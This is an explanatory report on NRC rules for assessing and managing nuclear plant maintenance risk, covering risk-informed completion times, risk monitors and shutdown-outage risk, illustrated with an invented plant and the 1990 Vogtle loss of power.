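Meanwhile, plants were doing more planned maintenance with the reactor running. Work at full power does not prolong the refuelling shutdown, during which the plant earns nothing. Travers (1999), in *Final Revision to 10 CFR 50.65 to Require Licensees to Perform Assessments*, cites two letters that the NRC sent to industry bodies in October 1994. James Taylor, then the NRC's executive director for operations, warned in one that preventive maintenance on several trains or systems at once could create configurations that were "detrimental to plant safety", even though no technical specification prohibited them. William Russell, who ran the NRC's reactor office, wrote in the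 other that allowed outage times did not address such combinations.

The NRC began inspecting plants against the rule when it took effect in July 1996. Talbot, Latta and Correia summarise 68 inspections of operating plants over the next two years, and report that owners had generally implemented the rule by following the industry guideline, NUMARC 93-01. But they had often ignored the recommendation on risk. A second NRC staff paper (1997) reports that inspectors found a substantial number of maintenance configurations that nobody had assessed, some of which significantly increased risk. The staff recommended making assessment compulsory, and Callan (1998), in *Proposed Revision to 10 CFR 50.65(a)(3)*, asked the commissioners to publish a draft.

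The draft went further than the final rule. It would have required owners to use each assessment to ensure that the plant did not enter "risk significant configurations" or configurations that degraded safety functions to an unacceptable level. The NRC received comments from 34 sources, 26 of them utilities with operating plants, and nearly all were concerned about the wording. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) called the terms new and subjective. Travers replied that they came from the NRC's own explanation of the 1991 rule. But he accepted that someone could read the draft as a ban on every risk-significant configuration, however small or brief the risk. The staff therefore replaced that wording with a duty to "manage" the increase in risk.

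This removed the draft's only upper limit, which was not numerical. The staff could have kept the ban and defined "risk significant", but they preferred to preserve the flexibility the rule gave owners.

NEI also complained that the new duty overlapped with the technical specifications, because an assessment might rule out an outage that the licence allowed. The NRC staff expected plants to comply with both. When only one item is out of service, plants can normally use its allowed outage time as the assessment, provided they exercise sound judgement, but they need a better method when several are out.

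The NRC published the amendment in July 1999 but delayed it until 28 November 2000 so that plants would have guidance first.

### What the paragraph requires

Under paragraph (a)(4), before maintenance begins, the owner "shall assess and manage the increase in risk" that the work may cause. Maintenance here includes routine tests, repairs, preventive work and post-maintenance tests. The owner may limit the assessment to equipment that a risk-informed evaluation has shown to be significant to public health and safety.

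Paragraph (a)(4) contains no numerical limit. The NRC writes in its instructions for judging violations, *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026), that the paragraph "neither prohibits nor explicitly discourages incurring maintenance risk". Plants may assess the risk by calculation, structured judgement or a mixture of the two.

The numbers come from section 11 of NUMARC 93-01, NEI's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015). The guideline states that an owner may comply with the rule in another way, but a plant that writes the numbers into its own procedures must follow them. The NRC (2018) endorsed revision 4F of the guideline, and its inspectors still used that revision in 2026.

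### Section 11 step by step

Staff begin by deciding what the assessment must cover. In the method Travers describes from the guideline's 1996 edition, they identify the safety functions that the plant must keep and the equipment that supports them, then consider the overall effect of taking some of that equipment out of service. At the invented plant, cooling the fuel after a loss of the grid depends on the two diesels, their fuel and switchgear, and the backup pump. A job can also affect risk without taking any of these out of service. The NRC expects plants to consider work that has often caused upsets, temporary modifications, flooding inside the plant and the condition of the containment. Revision 4 of the guideline added advice on fire.

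The staff must then decide which items count as out of service, and this is not always obvious during a test. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2020) lets a plant count an item under test as available if a starting signal would automatically override the test, or if an operator could restore the item promptly. The operator's steps must be few and simple, appear in a written procedure, and involve no diagnosis or repair. Anyone who would have to act at the item itself must stay there throughout the test. The NRC wants plants to rely only on actions that are virtually certain to succeed.

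Equipment can also fail its licence requirement and still count in the PRA. For example, a spray system designed for a large pipe break might not reach its required flow but could still supply enough water in a slower accident. It would be inoperable under the technical specifications but could receive partial credit in the risk assessment.

For a quantitative assessment, an analyst runs the PRA with the planned configuration and calculates the ICDP. The NRC subtracts the "zero-maintenance" CDF here, unlike in licence changes. This CDF assumes that all equipment in the model is available, as the invented plant's baseline does.

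Plants use qualitative methods to assess what their risk model leaves out. The NRC expects most plants to calculate risk while operating at power but not necessarily during shutdown, when staff may instead check that enough equipment is available for each safety function. Plants may also lack a model of large early releases, earthquakes or fires. Travers expected the depth of analysis to match the complexity of the configuration, so a brief judgement could be enough for a simple job.

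If equipment fails unexpectedly, the staff must update the assessment, but under the NRC's instructions this should not delay people who are restoring equipment or taking other precautions. If the staff restore the original configuration before finishing the assessment, they don't need to complete it.

Plants that follow the quantitative part of the guideline choose their response from three bands. The release column uses the incremental large early release probability (ILERP), which is the increase in LERF multiplied by the duration. It lists the values that NRC inspectors use alongside the core damage values.

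| ICDP | ILERP | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1E-6 | Below 1E-7 | Normal work controls |
| 1E-6 to 1E-5 | 1E-7 to 1E-6 | Risk management actions |
| Above 1E-5 | Above 1E-6 | The plant does not normally enter the configuration voluntarily |

According to the NRC, some plants' procedures prohibit configurations in the top band entirely, while others allow them under strict conditions, typically including extensive risk management actions and the plant manager's written permission. The guideline's ceiling of 1E-3 a year on momentary CDF applies separately.

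At the invented plant, planned work on one diesel would take 65 days to reach the top band, and the diesel's allowed outage time would run out long before that. With the backup pump out as well, the plant reaches the middle band in 15 hours and the top band in about 6 days. If each item had an allowed outage time of 72 hours, the technical specifications would allow both to be out together long enough to add 4.9E-6, well into the middle band, so here the assessment adds a constraint beyond the specifications.

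### Risk management actions

In the middle band, the staff must act to reduce the risk or control it more closely. The NRC gives many examples. Supervisors can make people aware of the risk by briefing the operators and the maintenance crew, asking an engineer who knows the system to attend, and announcing the plant's current risk band over the public address system. The crew can shorten the job by collecting parts and tools in advance, checking the valves and switches they will have to move, practising on a mock-up, and working nights as well as days. They may also prepare a plan for putting the equipment back quickly in an emergency.

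Other actions make risk accumulate more slowly. Managers can keep other work out of the switchyard, where a mistake could cut off grid power, and out of rooms that contain the remaining safety equipment. They can provide another way to do the job of the equipment that is out of service, or postpone other maintenance. The guideline also counts setting a risk threshold as risk management, where the plant does not normally choose to enter a configuration above that threshold.

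These actions differ in how much they reduce risk, and the NRC considers many of their effects impossible to quantify. Shortening a diesel outage from 60 hours to 40 removes a third of its added risk. A temporary generator reduces the calculated CDF if the analyst includes it in the model. A briefing may prevent an error, but it is hard to say how often. A plant could follow its procedures by using measures such as briefings without changing the calculated risk.

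### One week at the invented plant

Suppose planners draft a schedule with diesel A out for 60 hours from 6 a.m. on Monday, within a 72-hour allowed outage time, and the backup pump out for 16 of those hours on Tuesday. The overlap alone would add 5.96E-4 × 16/8760, or 1.09E-6, which is in the middle band. The planners therefore move the pump work to the following week, when it will add only 6.9E-8. The diesel work by itself adds 3.8E-7 and needs only normal controls. Rescheduling cuts the total for the two jobs from 1.4E-6 to about 4.5E-7 without reducing maintenance.

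Travers expected plans for such work to specify which equipment staff must protect, which they should restore first after another failure, and what they will do if the job overruns. Here the plan is to protect diesel B and the backup pump. On Friday the crew collect their parts and a supervisor cancels crane work in the switchyard. On Monday morning the operators check that the plant is still in the condition the analyst assumed, then take diesel A out of service.

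At 6 p.m. on Tuesday, an operator finds a serious leak in the backup pump and takes it out of service. CDF rises to 6.16E-4 a year. Mechanics start the repair at once while an analyst updates the assessment. The outage has added 2.3E-7 to the probability of core damage so far, and the added probability will reach 1E-6 in a little over 11 hours if both items stay out. The supervisor now knows how urgent the pump repair is. The mechanics finish it in 6 hours.

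The diesel crew finish late, and diesel A passes its test at 10 p.m. on Wednesday, after 64 hours. The outage has added 7.8E-7 to the probability of core damage, about twice the planned amount. Just over half of the increase came from the 6 hours without the pump. The plant stayed in the lowest band, but it would have left that band if the pump repair had taken until the next afternoon.

### How inspectors judge a poor assessment

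NRC inspectors mainly examine whether the plant assessed the risk correctly and responded as its procedures required. A plant that correctly calculates an increase of 5E-6 and takes all the prescribed actions has not violated paragraph (a)(4). But if it calculates 5E-7 for the same work, inspectors can measure how much it underestimated the risk.

They measure the error with the incremental core damage probability deficit:

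deficit = actual ICDP − ICDP that the plant calculated.

If the plant made no assessment, the deficit is the entire actual ICDP. If the actual ICDP is 1E-5 or more, inspectors also subtract 1E-6, because plants do not normally have to take special action below that level. Inspectors usually ask the plant to redo the calculation. An NRC risk analyst can do it independently if, for example, the plant's software cannot account for the higher chance of losing the grid during switchyard work.

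The deficit determines the seriousness of the finding, which the NRC expresses as a colour.

| Core damage deficit | Release deficit | Result before any credit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1E-7 | Up to 1E-8 | Minor, so not a finding |
| 1E-7 to 1E-6 | 1E-8 to 1E-7 | Green |
| 1E-6 to 1E-5 | 1E-7 to 1E-6 | White |
| 1E-5 to 1E-4 | 1E-6 to 1E-5 | Yellow |
| Above 1E-4 | Above 1E-5 | Red |

Risk management actions can lower the colour of a finding. Inspectors cannot measure most of the benefits, so they use a fixed rule. Effective actions from one or two of the guideline's four categories receive a credit of roughly a factor of three, and actions from three or more receive a factor of ten. Actions that the plant already included in its calculation do not count again. The rule makes findings quicker to settle, but because it counts categories, the credit may have little to do with how much the actions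 helped.

The NRC illustrates the process with three hypothetical cases. In one, a plant plans to have a diesel, a heat exchanger and an electrical breaker out for 100 hours. It calculates an increase in CDF of 8.76E-4 a year, and so an ICDP of 1.0E-5. The inspectors discover that the plant ignored maintenance on a battery in the other train and on switchyard equipment, and that contractors were using cranes near the switchyard. Missing parts and paperwork also extended the work by 18 hours. The correct increase in CDF is 6.09E-3 a year, so over 118 hours the actual ICDP is 8.2E-5. The deficit is

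8.2E-5 − 1.0E-5 − 1E-6 = 7.1E-5,

which makes the finding Yellow. The plant gets no credit because it took no adequate action in any category.

Most of this deficit comes from the omitted work. At the rate the plant's staff originally calculated, the 18 extra hours would have raised the ICDP only from 1.0E-5 to 1.2E-5. With the correct rate and no overrun, it would have been 7.0E-5. In the example, the plant also runs at six times the guideline's ceiling on momentary CDF without the staff knowing.

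A smaller omission can also matter if it hides that the risk has crossed into a higher band. In the second case, a plant calculates an ICDP of 1E-6 and uses normal controls, but its calculation leaves out a cooling system that is unavailable for 12 days. The actual figure is 2.09E-6, and the deficit of 1.09E-6 is just enough for a White finding. In the third case, the plant calculates 4.1E-6 correctly and takes actions in two categories, but not the ones its procedure requires to reduce the size of the risk. Credit for those two categories lowers the finding from White to Green.

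Before making any such calculation, inspectors use screening questions to rule out minor problems. They proceed if the plant relied on a faulty PRA model or input, or if its only failure was not taking required actions. Otherwise they proceed only if the correct risk was higher than the plant's figure and would have led to a higher band or further actions. Suppose the invented plant had not assessed its 60-hour diesel outage. The correct risk of 3.8E-7 requires only normal controls, so the inspectors would probably treat the omission as minor. The duty covers all maintenance, but skipping an assessment has few regulatory consequences if the risk turns out to be low.

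### Rule changes under Executive Order 14300

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The two large proposals that followed in July and September 2026 were not yet final in early October. Neither appears to target the Maintenance Rule or 10 CFR 50.36, the regulation on technical specifications.

The July proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, lists neither regulation among its major provisions. It does list a change to 10 CFR 50.59, which governs the changes a plant may make without the NRC's prior approval. Under that change, owners could use quantitative risk results to show that a plant change causes no more than a minimal increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunctions. The NRC would also let plants propose risk-informed alternatives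 to some prescriptive requirements. Both would give PRA more influence on plant operations, but neither would add a limit to paragraph (a)(4).

The September proposal includes changes to event reporting, record-keeping and how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants. Neither regulation is on gHale's list of changes. The NRC will take comments for 30 days after publication, and a final rule must then go through another White House review. Such reviews of NRC rules have averaged 70 days, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026).

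The NRC (2026) has finished one relevant rule, Part 53, an alternative set of regulations for future plants that took effect on 29 April. The rule grew out of an earlier law, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act. In Part 53, *10 C.F.R. § 53.715* repeats the duty to assess and manage maintenance risk in almost the same words, again without a numerical limit. Its paragraph on the duty omits the sentence that lets existing plants narrow the assessment.

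Enforcement also changed on 18 May 2026, when the NRC's revised instructions for judging maintenance findings took effect after an ADVANCE Act review of its inspections. The previous version rated every finding with a deficit below 1E-6 as Green. The new one lets inspectors dismiss deficits up to 1E-7 as minor. A deficit of 1E-7 is about as much risk as 16 hours of planned work on one diesel would add at the invented plant.

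## Time limits calculated for the plant's actual configuration

When the backup pump leaked during the diesel work, staff at the invented plant recalculated the risk, but the diesel's allowed outage time stayed at 72 hours. Some US plants have licences that let them use such a calculation to extend the limit. The extended limit, called a risk-informed completion time (RICT), depends on everything that is out of service at the time and cannot exceed 30 days.

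The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, published an early version of the method in 2003 as *Risk-Managed Technical Specification (RMTS) Guidelines*. The Nuclear Energy Institute published a later version, NEI 06-09, in November 2006, and the NRC approved it in May 2007.

A plant adopts the procedure by amending its licence. The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation* is a template for reviewing applications for this amendment and includes the standard licence wording. Each ordinary time limit stays in the technical specifications, with the RICT as an alternative.

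### From the ordinary limit to the 30-day maximum

Suppose the invented plant has adopted the programme and plans a 20-day overhaul of diesel A. For the first 72 hours the ordinary limit applies, as it would at any other plant. To continue past that point, the staff need two figures from the risk model:

- The risk management action time is how long the outage takes to add 1E-6 to the probability of core damage. If the staff expect the outage to last longer than this, they must take risk management actions.
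- The calculated limit is how long the outage takes to add 1E-5.

The corresponding values for a large early release are 1E-7 and 1E-6, and the plant uses whichever limit it would reach first. All four values match the bands in the industry's maintenance guidance. The calculations here again assume that the plant would reach the core damage values first.

With diesel A out for planned work, the added CDF is 5.58E-5 a year, so the accumulated added risk reaches 1E-6 after 6.5 days and 1E-5 after 65 days. The 30-day maximum applies because it is shorter than 65 days. The crew have time for their overhaul, which will add 3.1E-6 if it takes 20 days.

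Since the overhaul will last more than 6.5 days, the plant must also take risk management actions. The NRC's reviewers pointed out that an early draft of the guidelines did not require plants to act until the accumulated risk reached the threshold, which could be three days into an outage with a 30-day limit. Under the approved version, if planners expect to pass the threshold, the plant must act at the earliest appropriate time. At the invented plant, that could mean cancelling switchyard work before the diesel overhaul begins.

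If the diesel is still out of service after 30 days, the operators must shut the reactor down. In the NRC's example, they have 6 hours to shut it down and 36 hours to cool it down. They may stop the shutdown if the crew restores the equipment in the meantime.

The programme allows ten times as much added risk per outage as the NRC normally accepts for a permanent change to a fixed limit. In exchange, the plant has to calculate the risk of its actual configuration, take action when the added risk exceeds 1E-6, and periodically check the combined effect of all its extensions.

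The 30-day maximum applies however low the calculated risk is. The NRC considers it long enough for repairs without leaving equipment out of service excessively. It also gives some protection against errors in the risk model. A 30-day diesel outage adds an estimated 4.6E-6 to the probability of core damage, so the true rate would have to be more than twice the estimate for the outage to add 1E-5. This protection shrinks as the estimated rate rises, and it is gone once the added CDF exceeds about 1.2E-4 a year. Above that rate, the calculated limit is shorter than 30 days, and any underestimate of the risk makes it too long.

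### Recalculating when the plant changes

The staff must revise the limit whenever a change in the plant's configuration could shorten it. They do so before a planned change. After an unplanned change, they have 12 hours or the equipment's ordinary time limit, whichever is shorter.

Suppose the backup pump develops its leak 10 days into the overhaul. The diesel outage has added 1.5E-6, which leaves 8.5E-6. With the pump also out, the added CDF is 5.96E-4 a year, and the remainder will last only 5.2 days. The new limit is about 15 days from the start of the diesel outage, which is too short for the 20-day job. If the mechanics repair the pump in 2 days, the total reaches 4.8E-6, and the remainder will last another 34 days with only the diesel out. The 30-day maximum then applies again, and the diesel crew can finish.

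If a revised limit is shorter than the time that has already passed, the period allowed for shutting down the plant starts at once. A late recalculation can therefore leave the operators no time for repairs.

Risk also accumulates while the analyst works. With the diesel and the pump both out, the invented plant would add 8.2E-7 in the 12 hours before the calculation was due. A plant whose CDF had risen to 1E-2 a year would add 1.4E-5 in the same time, which is more than the whole allowance. The operators therefore have to recognise a very dangerous configuration without waiting for the result.

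The following table gives the limit on the diesel outage for several configurations, assuming each one lasts from the start.

| Configuration | Added CDF (per year) | Time to add 1E-6 | Time to add 1E-5 | Limit that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel A out, planned work | 5.58E-5 | 6.5 days | 65 days | 30 days |
| Diesel A failed, cause unknown | 2.06E-4 | 43 hours | 18 days | 18 days |
| Diesel A and backup pump out, planned work | 5.96E-4 | 15 hours | 6.1 days | 6.1 days |
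| Diesel A failed, cause unknown, and backup pump out | 2.10E-3 | 4 hours | 42 hours | 72 hours |
| Both diesels out | 3.00E-3 | 3 hours | 29 hours | No extension allowed |

In the fourth configuration, the calculated limit is shorter than the ordinary 72 hours, but the plant may still use all 72 because a RICT can only lengthen the outage that the technical specifications permit. The plant must still manage the risk during that time under the Maintenance Rule.

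### Configurations that the programme excludes

With both diesels out, the formula gives 29 hours, but the plant may not use it. The NRC bars calculated limits when a system can no longer perform its safety function, even if nothing else fails. The operators must then follow the existing technical specifications. The NRC relies on this rule to preserve defence in depth, because it ensures that every extension begins with at least one working way to perform the function.

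The plant's licence defines what counts as losing a function. For example, a plant that loses both of its connections to the grid might still qualify for an extension, because its diesel generators can supply the safety equipment. For instruments that trigger safety systems, the NRC looks for at least one other way to trigger them, such as a different automatic signal or an operator's action.

Plants also may not voluntarily enter a configuration with a total CDF above 1E-3 a year or a LERF above 1E-4 a year. At the invented plant, staff could not start planned work on the pump after an unexplained diesel failure, because CDF would be 2.1E-3 a year. If the pump broke down instead, the plant would exceed the limit involuntarily and the staff would have to respond.

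A plant can use the programme only in operating states that its risk model covers. The model always covers operation at power. To use the programme in other states, the plant must show that its model is adequate for them.

### After an unexplained failure

Suppose diesel A fails during a routine test and nobody knows why. The staff have the ordinary 72 hours to find out whether diesel B has the same fault. If they establish that it does not, they can treat B as a normal working diesel, and the limit is 30 days. If B has the same fault and cannot run either, the plant has lost the function the diesels provide and cannot use a calculated limit.

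If they still do not know after 72 hours, the licence allows two ways to account for a shared cause. One is to raise B's failure probability in the calculation from 0.02 to 0.07. The added CDF is then 2.06E-4 a year, and the limit falls to about 18 days.

Alternatively, they can take risk management actions that the calculation does not already include. The actions must support the remaining equipment that does the same job and, if practicable, reduce the frequency of events that would require it. At the invented plant, the staff might keep other work away from diesel B and the backup pump, and stop any work that could disturb the grid connection. The calculation would keep the figure of 0.02 for diesel B, so the limit would be 30 days.

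The NRC accepts either approach because the calculation reduces the time at risk, while the actions help keep other equipment available or make an accident less likely to begin. But the two do not necessarily give equal protection. If B's failure probability really is 0.07 and the actions have no effect, 30 days adds 1.7E-5, well over the intended limit of 1E-5. The actions would have to remove about 41 per cent of the added risk to meet that limit, and the licence does not require the plant to show that they do. A plant that wants more time for repairs therefore has a reason to choose the actions over the calculation.

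This is still stricter than the NRC staff's 2007 proposal, which did not require plants to adjust the calculated time for a possible shared cause, since plants already had to check redundant equipment promptly after a failure. Plants only had to consider additional risk management actions during that check.

### Risk monitors

Operators cannot run a full PRA each time a pump fails, so plants use software called a risk monitor or configuration risk management tool. Analysts build it from the plant's PRA, which normally calculates average risk over the year. They replace the PRA's assumptions about average maintenance with the actual state of each item, and they adjust the frequency of initiating events that the configuration could affect. They must also set a suitable cutoff for discarding minor cut sets and compare the tool's results with the original model's.

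According to the NRC's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilistic Risk* (2007), the industry used two kinds of software. Programs such as EOOS and Safety Monitor calculated the risk of a configuration on demand. Others, including RASCal and Sentinel, looked up results that analysts had calculated in advance.

The South Texas Project, a plant that volunteered to try the method, chose the lookup approach. Its tool, RICTCal, stored the CDF and LERF of more than 20,000 configurations. Analysts could check these results in advance, and operators could find a time limit without knowing how to run a PRA. A database of this size cannot cover every configuration, because just 15 items that can each be in or out of service form 32,768 combinations. For a configuration outside the database, operators called a PRA engineer, who was available at all hours.

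In June 2006, four experienced PRA analysts and several other NRC staff spent three and a half days auditing the plant. They examined its procedures, its training, and its fire and earthquake models, which the engineering standards did not yet cover. They also interviewed employees, including an instrument technician and a shift supervisor, about how the plant used risk information. The auditors concluded that the models and procedures appeared sufficient and that the plant's assumptions were generally conservative. For example, its earthquake model assumed complete correlation between equipment failures.

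The audit also found gaps. The PRA did not fully model some equipment covered by the technical specifications, so the plant could not use calculated limits for that equipment until it improved the model. The team had trouble telling which function in the tool corresponded to certain specifications. The results of the plant's uncertainty analysis were not ready, so the team could review only the plan for the analysis.

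An error in converting the PRA into the tool could give operators the wrong limit even if the PRA was sound. In 2007, the NRC staff told their advisers that nobody peer-reviewed the tool itself, but that it had to meet requirements for software quality, training and control of changes. In its later template, the NRC describes an acceptance test, run after each model update, that checks the conversion and confirms that each plant component corresponds to the right event in the model.

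### Questions from the advisory committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts who advise the NRC, reviewed the method before the staff approved it. Its PRA subcommittee, chaired by George Apostolakis, later an NRC commissioner, discussed the draft in April 2006. The members wanted to understand how a plant would turn its PRA into the operators' tool before endorsing the method. They asked the staff to return after visiting the trial plants, and the staff returned on 23 March 2007.

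At that meeting, Mario Bonaca asked whether it was still worthwhile to lengthen fixed limits permanently once a plant could calculate its limits. The staff replied that plants might still want longer fixed limits where the existing ones were very short. The participants agreed that calculated limits were mainly useful for unexpected conditions, rather than planned outages of a single system. For example, the invented plant's owner could have asked the NRC for a one-time extension months before the overhaul, but could not have anticipated the pump leak on the tenth day.

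Said Abdel-Khalik asked whether the calculations had shown any ordinary limit to be too long. Jay Phelps, the operations manager at South Texas, said the plant had found none. The staff had considered abolishing the ordinary limits but decided against it because of practical problems. For example, if someone discovered a fault in the risk monitor, the plant would immediately need another way to decide how long equipment could stay out of service. Keeping the ordinary limits avoids this problem, but it also means a calculation cannot shorten them.

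Apostolakis was concerned about uncertainty. In their draft evaluation, the staff cited an EPRI method for identifying the most important uncertainties, but stated that they had not reviewed it and neither endorsed nor rejected it. The staff said their review was under way. Rick Grantom of South Texas said the plant made conservative assumptions where uncertainties were large. Ken Canavan of EPRI argued that the results would be conservative because operators would know their plant's actual condition better than the model did.

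The NRC later answered more generally in its template that most uncertainties largely cancel when one CDF is subtracted from the other, except those about accidents that the missing equipment protects against. If the invented plant lost the grid twice as often as its analysts thought, the correct limit after an unexplained diesel failure would be 9 days instead of 18. For planned work, the correct limit would be 33 days instead of 65, but the 30-day maximum would apply either way. The maximum therefore protects the plant from this error only during planned work, which is the less dangerous case.

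Apostolakis also asked whether adding up the risk of individual extensions was consistent with Regulatory Guide 1.174, which concerns changes relative to a plant's baseline. He asked the staff to address this with the full committee in April. The subcommittee acknowledged that the programme was beneficial, and the staff approved NEI 06-09 on 17 May 2007.

A longer disagreement was over the guideline letting plants take credit, when calculating a limit, for equipment that was formally inoperable but could still do its job. Some NRC staff had opposed this, so the team revised its draft. One example in the revised draft was a damaged support on a pipe that all trains of a system share. Every train is then formally inoperable, but the system would still work in any accident except an earthquake. The draft would have allowed a calculated limit if the PRA could calculate the earthquake risk. It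 would not have allowed one for a pump that failed its pressure test, because the cause might be unknown and the pump might deteriorate further.

### Why the NRC suspended its first template

South Texas had first applied in August 2004 and submitted a revised application in June 2006. In March 2007 NRC staff expected to approve it that summer and to approve a second trial plant, Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, shortly afterwards. For wider use, the Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF), a joint body of the reactor owners' groups, wrote a standard licence change called TSTF-505. The NRC announced in March 2012 that plants could adopt its first revision.

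While reviewing applications from individual plants, the NRC staff found problems with this template. On 15 November 2016 they told the task force about them and suspended approval. Most of the problems involved using calculated limits when all trains of a required system were inoperable, as in the pipe-support example. Several plants had applications under review at the time. Vogtle, in Georgia, obtained its own approval in 2017, before a new template was ready.

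The industry conceded this point. In its 2017 model application, the TSTF told plants to exclude any condition that left too little operable equipment to perform the safety function. The second revision, from July 2018, also excludes these conditions. A plant may still take partial credit for a degraded item in an inoperable train, but the other equipment must be able to perform the safety function without it.

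This change makes the programme less flexible. A plant with the damaged pipe support might have to shut down even if its PRA showed a very small risk. But no extension now depends on an argument that a system with every train inoperable would still work. Such an argument is hard to check in the hours after a failure, when the staff may know little about the cause.

The model application also requires a plant to show that the total CDF from its PRA is below 1E-4 a year and total LERF is below 1E-5. If these figures depend on an unfinished modification, the plant must show that it already meets the limits or accept a licence condition that delays the programme. The owner must also report the problems that independent reviewers found in the PRA and how it resolved each one.

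The PRA must cover more hazards than ordinary maintenance assessments require. It must include internal fires and floods, as well as any other significant hazard, such as earthquakes. A plant with no earthquake model can add a fixed allowance large enough to cover the risk. At the invented plant, an allowance of 5E-5 a year would shorten the limit after an unexplained diesel failure from 18 days to 14. A fixed allowance might be too small for some configurations, so the owner must show that it is sufficient for every use or have a procedure for checking individual cases.

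A plant sometimes has more work to do after approval before it can start using the programme. When the NRC approved the programme for Monticello, in Minnesota, it gave the owner 180 days to implement the amendment, which included completing a list of outstanding items. Once a programme is running, staff must record when each extension starts and ends, the risk of each configuration, the actions they take and the total added risk.

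### The 2023 revision

Under TSTF-505, a plant could calculate limits only with PRA methods that the NRC had approved for its programme or for general use. Any other method required a licence amendment, which slowed improvements to the model. In 2023 the NRC approved another standard change, TSTF-591, which relaxes this requirement. The TSTF (2024) reissued TSTF-591 with a small correction to the wording for one group of plants.

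A plant that adopts TSTF-591 lists in its licence the hazards that each calculation must include and how the plant assesses each hazard. For example, it might list a PRA for fires and a fixed allowance for earthquakes. Changing from one kind of assessment to another still requires the NRC's approval. The plant must maintain and upgrade its PRA under the 2020 edition of Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC's guide to judging whether a PRA is acceptable.

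A newly developed method no longer needs individual approval if it passes an independent peer review under rules that the NRC has endorsed. Before first using the method, the plant's owner sends the NRC a report on why the method is acceptable, which models now use it and which key assumptions have changed. If reviewers have an unresolved finding about the method itself, the owner may not use it without the NRC's permission. A finding about how one plant applied the method does not necessarily prevent its use, but the owner must explain how it dealt with the problem.

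The NRC's *Draft Model Safety Evaluation* for plants adopting the change confirms that a plant can use an accepted method without the NRC staff acting first. Plants can therefore correct a crude or outdated model sooner. But a flawed method could lengthen outages before anyone at the NRC has examined it in detail, so catching flaws depends more on the peer reviewers.

If a plant underestimates the risk, the NRC measures the error with the same core damage deficit it uses for maintenance assessments. Suppose the invented plant ignores the possible shared cause after its diesel fails, takes no extra actions, and runs for 14 days. It calculates an ICDP of 2.1E-6, but the correct figure is 7.9E-6. The deficit of 5.8E-6 would make the finding White, even though a correct calculation would have allowed an 18-day outage.

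## Risk during refuelling outages and the risk of shutting down

If equipment stays out of service past its time limit, the operators must shut the reactor down. This rule is based on the assumption that the plant is safer shut down, which is usually true. But a reactor that is shut down can still suffer core damage, and shutting it down adds some risk. Anyone who copied the rule for AI systems would need to find a state that is likewise safer than continued operation.

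### How a shut-down reactor can lose its cooling

Decay heat continues throughout a refuelling outage, so pumps must keep circulating water between the reactor and a heat exchanger, a process engineers call residual heat removal. Much of the plant's other protection is missing then.

In a pressurised-water reactor, crews often drain part of the cooling system so that they can work inside the steam generators. At the lowest level, called mid-loop, the water only partly fills the large pipes that leave the reactor vessel. This smaller volume heats up faster. The cooling pumps also draw from those pipes, so a slight drop in level can let air in and stop them. The NRC's *Shutdown Operations Significance Determination Process* (2005) counts an accidental loss of two inches of water at mid-loop as a loss of control, compared with two feet at higher levels.

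Crews also open the barriers that would hold radioactivity in. With the cooling system open, the steam generators may be unable to remove heat. The containment hatches may also be open to let people and equipment through. According to the NRC's *Shutdown and Low-Power Operation at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (1993), a long loss of cooling could cause temporary seals to fail and more water to drain out, while steam and radiation could make the containment hard to close.

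Technical specifications require less equipment during an outage than at power. In 1993 the standard version did not require two working on-site power sources, even when the water level was low. But the fuel gives off less heat than just after shutdown, which usually leaves more time to respond. The NRC also found that passive cooling could delay or prevent a severe accident in a pressurised-water reactor, but plants had no procedures or training for it.

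### The loss of power at Vogtle

On 20 March 1990, Unit 1 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia was about four weeks into a refuelling outage, with its water at mid-loop. Mechanics had disassembled one of the unit's two emergency diesels. One of the two transformers that brought grid power to the safety equipment was also out for maintenance, so the other supplied both trains. A single pump kept the water at about 90°F (32°C). The containment hatches and part of the cooling system were open.

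The NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-25* (1990) gives a preliminary account of what followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9:20 a.m. | A truck carrying fuel and lubricants backs into a support in the switchyard. Unit 1 loses its remaining transformer and the cooling pump stops. Diesel A starts, then stops after 80 seconds. |
| About 9:38 | Operators reset the diesel's controls. It starts again and runs for 70 seconds. |
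| 9:40 | The plant declares a site area emergency. |
| 9:56 | Operators start the diesel in an emergency mode that bypasses most of its protective trips. It keeps running, and they restart the pump. |
| 10:15 | The plant downgrades the emergency to an alert. |
| 11:03 | Workers finish closing the containment. |
| 11:40 | The second transformer is back in service. |

In the 36 minutes without power, the water warmed by about 1.3°F a minute, reaching 136°F (58°C). At that rate it would have boiled about an hour later, at around 10:55. Workers did not finish closing the containment until 11:03. They may have hurried less once cooling was back, but if the third start had failed, the water might have boiled while the containment was still open. It would have taken longer still to boil down far enough to expose the fuel.

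Electricity was available nearby the whole time. Unit 1's ordinary equipment still had grid power by another route, and Unit 2 had lost power only momentarily. But the electrical system was not designed for easily connecting either supply to Unit 1's safety equipment. The plant had no procedure for doing so, and the NRC did not require one.

In April 1990 the NRC still did not know why the diesel had stopped. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #45* attributes the failure to a sensor in the diesel's cooling system that had failed 69 times since 1985 without anyone fixing it. If so, planners using a list of equipment in service would have relied on a diesel that was listed as working but had a known defect.

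Before Vogtle, the Palisades plant in Michigan had also lost all AC power in this way during a refuelling outage. Staff deliberately cut off grid power, which stopped the only available cooling-water pump. The one diesel generator still running needed that water, so it overheated and operators had to stop it. The reactor was empty at the time, so the plant lost cooling only for the fuel in its storage pool.

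A year after Vogtle, electricity arced between power lines and the boom of a machine at Diablo Canyon in California while a backup transformer was out for maintenance. The unit lost all grid power, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #46* reports that its three diesel generators started and powered the essential equipment.

### Safety functions and time to boiling

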